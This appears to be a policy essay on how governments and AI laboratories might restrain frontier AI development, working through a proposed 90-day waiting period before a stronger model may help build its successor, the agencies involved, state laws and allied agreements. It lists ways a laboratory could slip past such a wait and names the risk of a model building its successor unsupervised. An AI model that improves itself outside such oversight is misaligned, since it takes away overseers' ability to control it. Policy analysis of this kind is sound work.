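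The larger weakness is that each laboratory would approve its own progress. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each would adopt the common limits and commit not to cross them until it could understand and monitor AI well enough. If five laboratories each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping that promise, the chance that all five would keep it is 59 percent. Antitrust officials could also object to competitors agreeing to hold back their products. Altman and Pachocki have separately called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body could judge the safeguards, but only where governments let it.

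### Following a 90-day wait through the government

Suppose Congress enacts Amodei's proposed waiting period, sets it at 90 days and puts a new agency in charge of it. If a laboratory finishes a much stronger model on 1 March 2027, its researchers may not use that model to improve a successor until 30 May.

Someone first has to decide whether the wait applies. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and the laboratory sees the test results before anyone else. The laboratory could also avoid a 10 percent trigger by improving the model in five steps of 2 percent each, which together add up to more than 10 percent. The NSA already runs a classified cyber test under the June executive order. If it rated the model as unremarkable, the laboratory could cite that official opinion against the agency enforcing the wait.

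During the wait, the embedded evaluators have to tell forbidden research from ordinary work. Amodei described a spectrum that runs from writing code to filter data, which companies have had models do for years, to a model that builds its successor alone. The wait would not by itself stop sales, so a rival laboratory could rent the model for its own research. Amodei's wording would also forbid that research, but the cloud provider would see the account and not necessarily the purpose. Commerce could meanwhile send another letter cutting off foreign users, including the laboratory's own foreign staff, as it did in June.

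The Energy Department, whose national laboratories do AI research, might claim an exception under its own statutes. The White House might tell the agency to shorten the wait for the sake of competition with China. The developer might also sue. Judge Lin suspended the orders against Anthropic 27 days after the President's post but took five more months to reach a final ruling. On that timetable, the wait would end before the final judgment, so an interim order would decide the outcome.

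Other governments could make a federal restriction stricter or easier to evade. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law, which would let California require 120 days. A laboratory with an office in London might do the forbidden work there, unless Congress wrote the law to cover a company's foreign operations and British officials cooperated.

| Stage | Could permit | Could block | Could fail to notice |
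|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the wait applies | NSA | | The laboratory |
| Watching the laboratory's research | | | Embedded evaluators |
| Use by customers | | Commerce | Cloud provider |
| Exceptions | Energy Department, White House | | |
| Lawsuit | Federal court | | |
| States and allies | An ally that hosts an office | A stricter state | |

That makes ten points: five where another body could permit, two where one could block and three where one could miss something. If each of the five let a laboratory out of the wait one time in twenty, and their decisions were independent, about 23 percent of waits would fail. Congress could remove the NSA and the Energy Department from the list by making the agency's ruling final and giving it sole power over exceptions, which would cut that to about 14 percent. The other three would be harder to deal with. A missed breach is worse than a bad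 exception in one respect, since an exception leaves a decision that somebody can later challenge.

Even a wait that everyone obeyed would gain only limited time. Lifland's model generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. It gives a median delay of about two months before AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all office work, with wide uncertainty around both. Anthropic's trial wait of 14 days would delay these milestones by roughly two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it in place throughout. If the danger is one laboratory letting a model build its successor unsupervised, a single failed wait could undo most of the benefit.

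### Ways of arranging the authority

A single licensing agency would shorten the table most. It could keep one list, give one answer and have technical staff work alongside the officials who hold the legal power. CAISI and Commerce's licensing officials have not managed this even within one department. But the controls would then depend on whoever runs the agency. An unwilling head could stall a control, as Lutnick reportedly did with chips, and companies seeking favours would need to win over only one office. The agency would also be unlikely to check its own unlawful orders.

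Congress could instead choose a lead agency whose list binds the others, with every waiver entered in a shared register. Homeland Security's Kaspersky order worked roughly this way, without the register, and Australia's Deny List comes close. Agencies would keep their own staff and do their own removals, but a user refused by one office could no longer hide that refusal from the next. A register of which units use which banned models, and why, would be valuable to foreign spies, so the intelligence agencies would ask to stay off it, although outsiders most need to trace their waivers. A list also goes out of date quickly, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard.

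Deliberately giving several bodies the same job is easier to justify for inspection than for permission. A second inspector would help most at the three points in the table where a problem could go unnoticed. For example, the evaluators could count research jobs while the agency separately collected cloud billing records. But each inspector may become less careful because the other exists, and developers would have to open their systems to both. There is much less reason to have several bodies grant permission unless all of them must agree. In that case, good lawyers could not get a laboratory approved sooner, but every laboratory would have to wait for the slowest office.

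The dispute over state law involves the same tradeoff. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California generally allows 15 days for a report and New York 72 hours, so a developer covered by both must in effect report within 72 hours. Neither state runs a licensing system for models. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so Congress and the courts will decide the outcome.

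The best argument for federal override is that developers will rarely build one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state's rules end up applying nationwide, though the rest of the country never voted on them. This would matter much more if a state began blocking models instead of only requiring reports. The best argument against override is that there is hardly any federal law on frontier models to replace the state laws. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei, who opposed the 2025 attempt at override, as wanting any federal bill to be mainly a floor. Mowshowitz himself would allow override only on the specific matters that a federal law already covers. Incident reporting would be an easy matter to override, since one federal deadline could replace the two state deadlines with little loss.

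Allies could also agree to accept one another's tests and approvals. A developer would then need one evaluation instead of several, and a government that relied on an American model would have a claim to it independent of any commercial contract. Allied teams had no such claim when Commerce's June order cut them off. There is political interest in a similar agreement. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI.

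If allies recognised each other's approvals, one ally's permission would apply in all of them, and developers would learn which ally approved models most easily. Allies can avoid this by recognising each other's tests but making their own decisions, though they may then reach different answers from the same results. This approach still depends on testers getting early access, which the UK's AI Security Institute did not have to Mythos 5.1.
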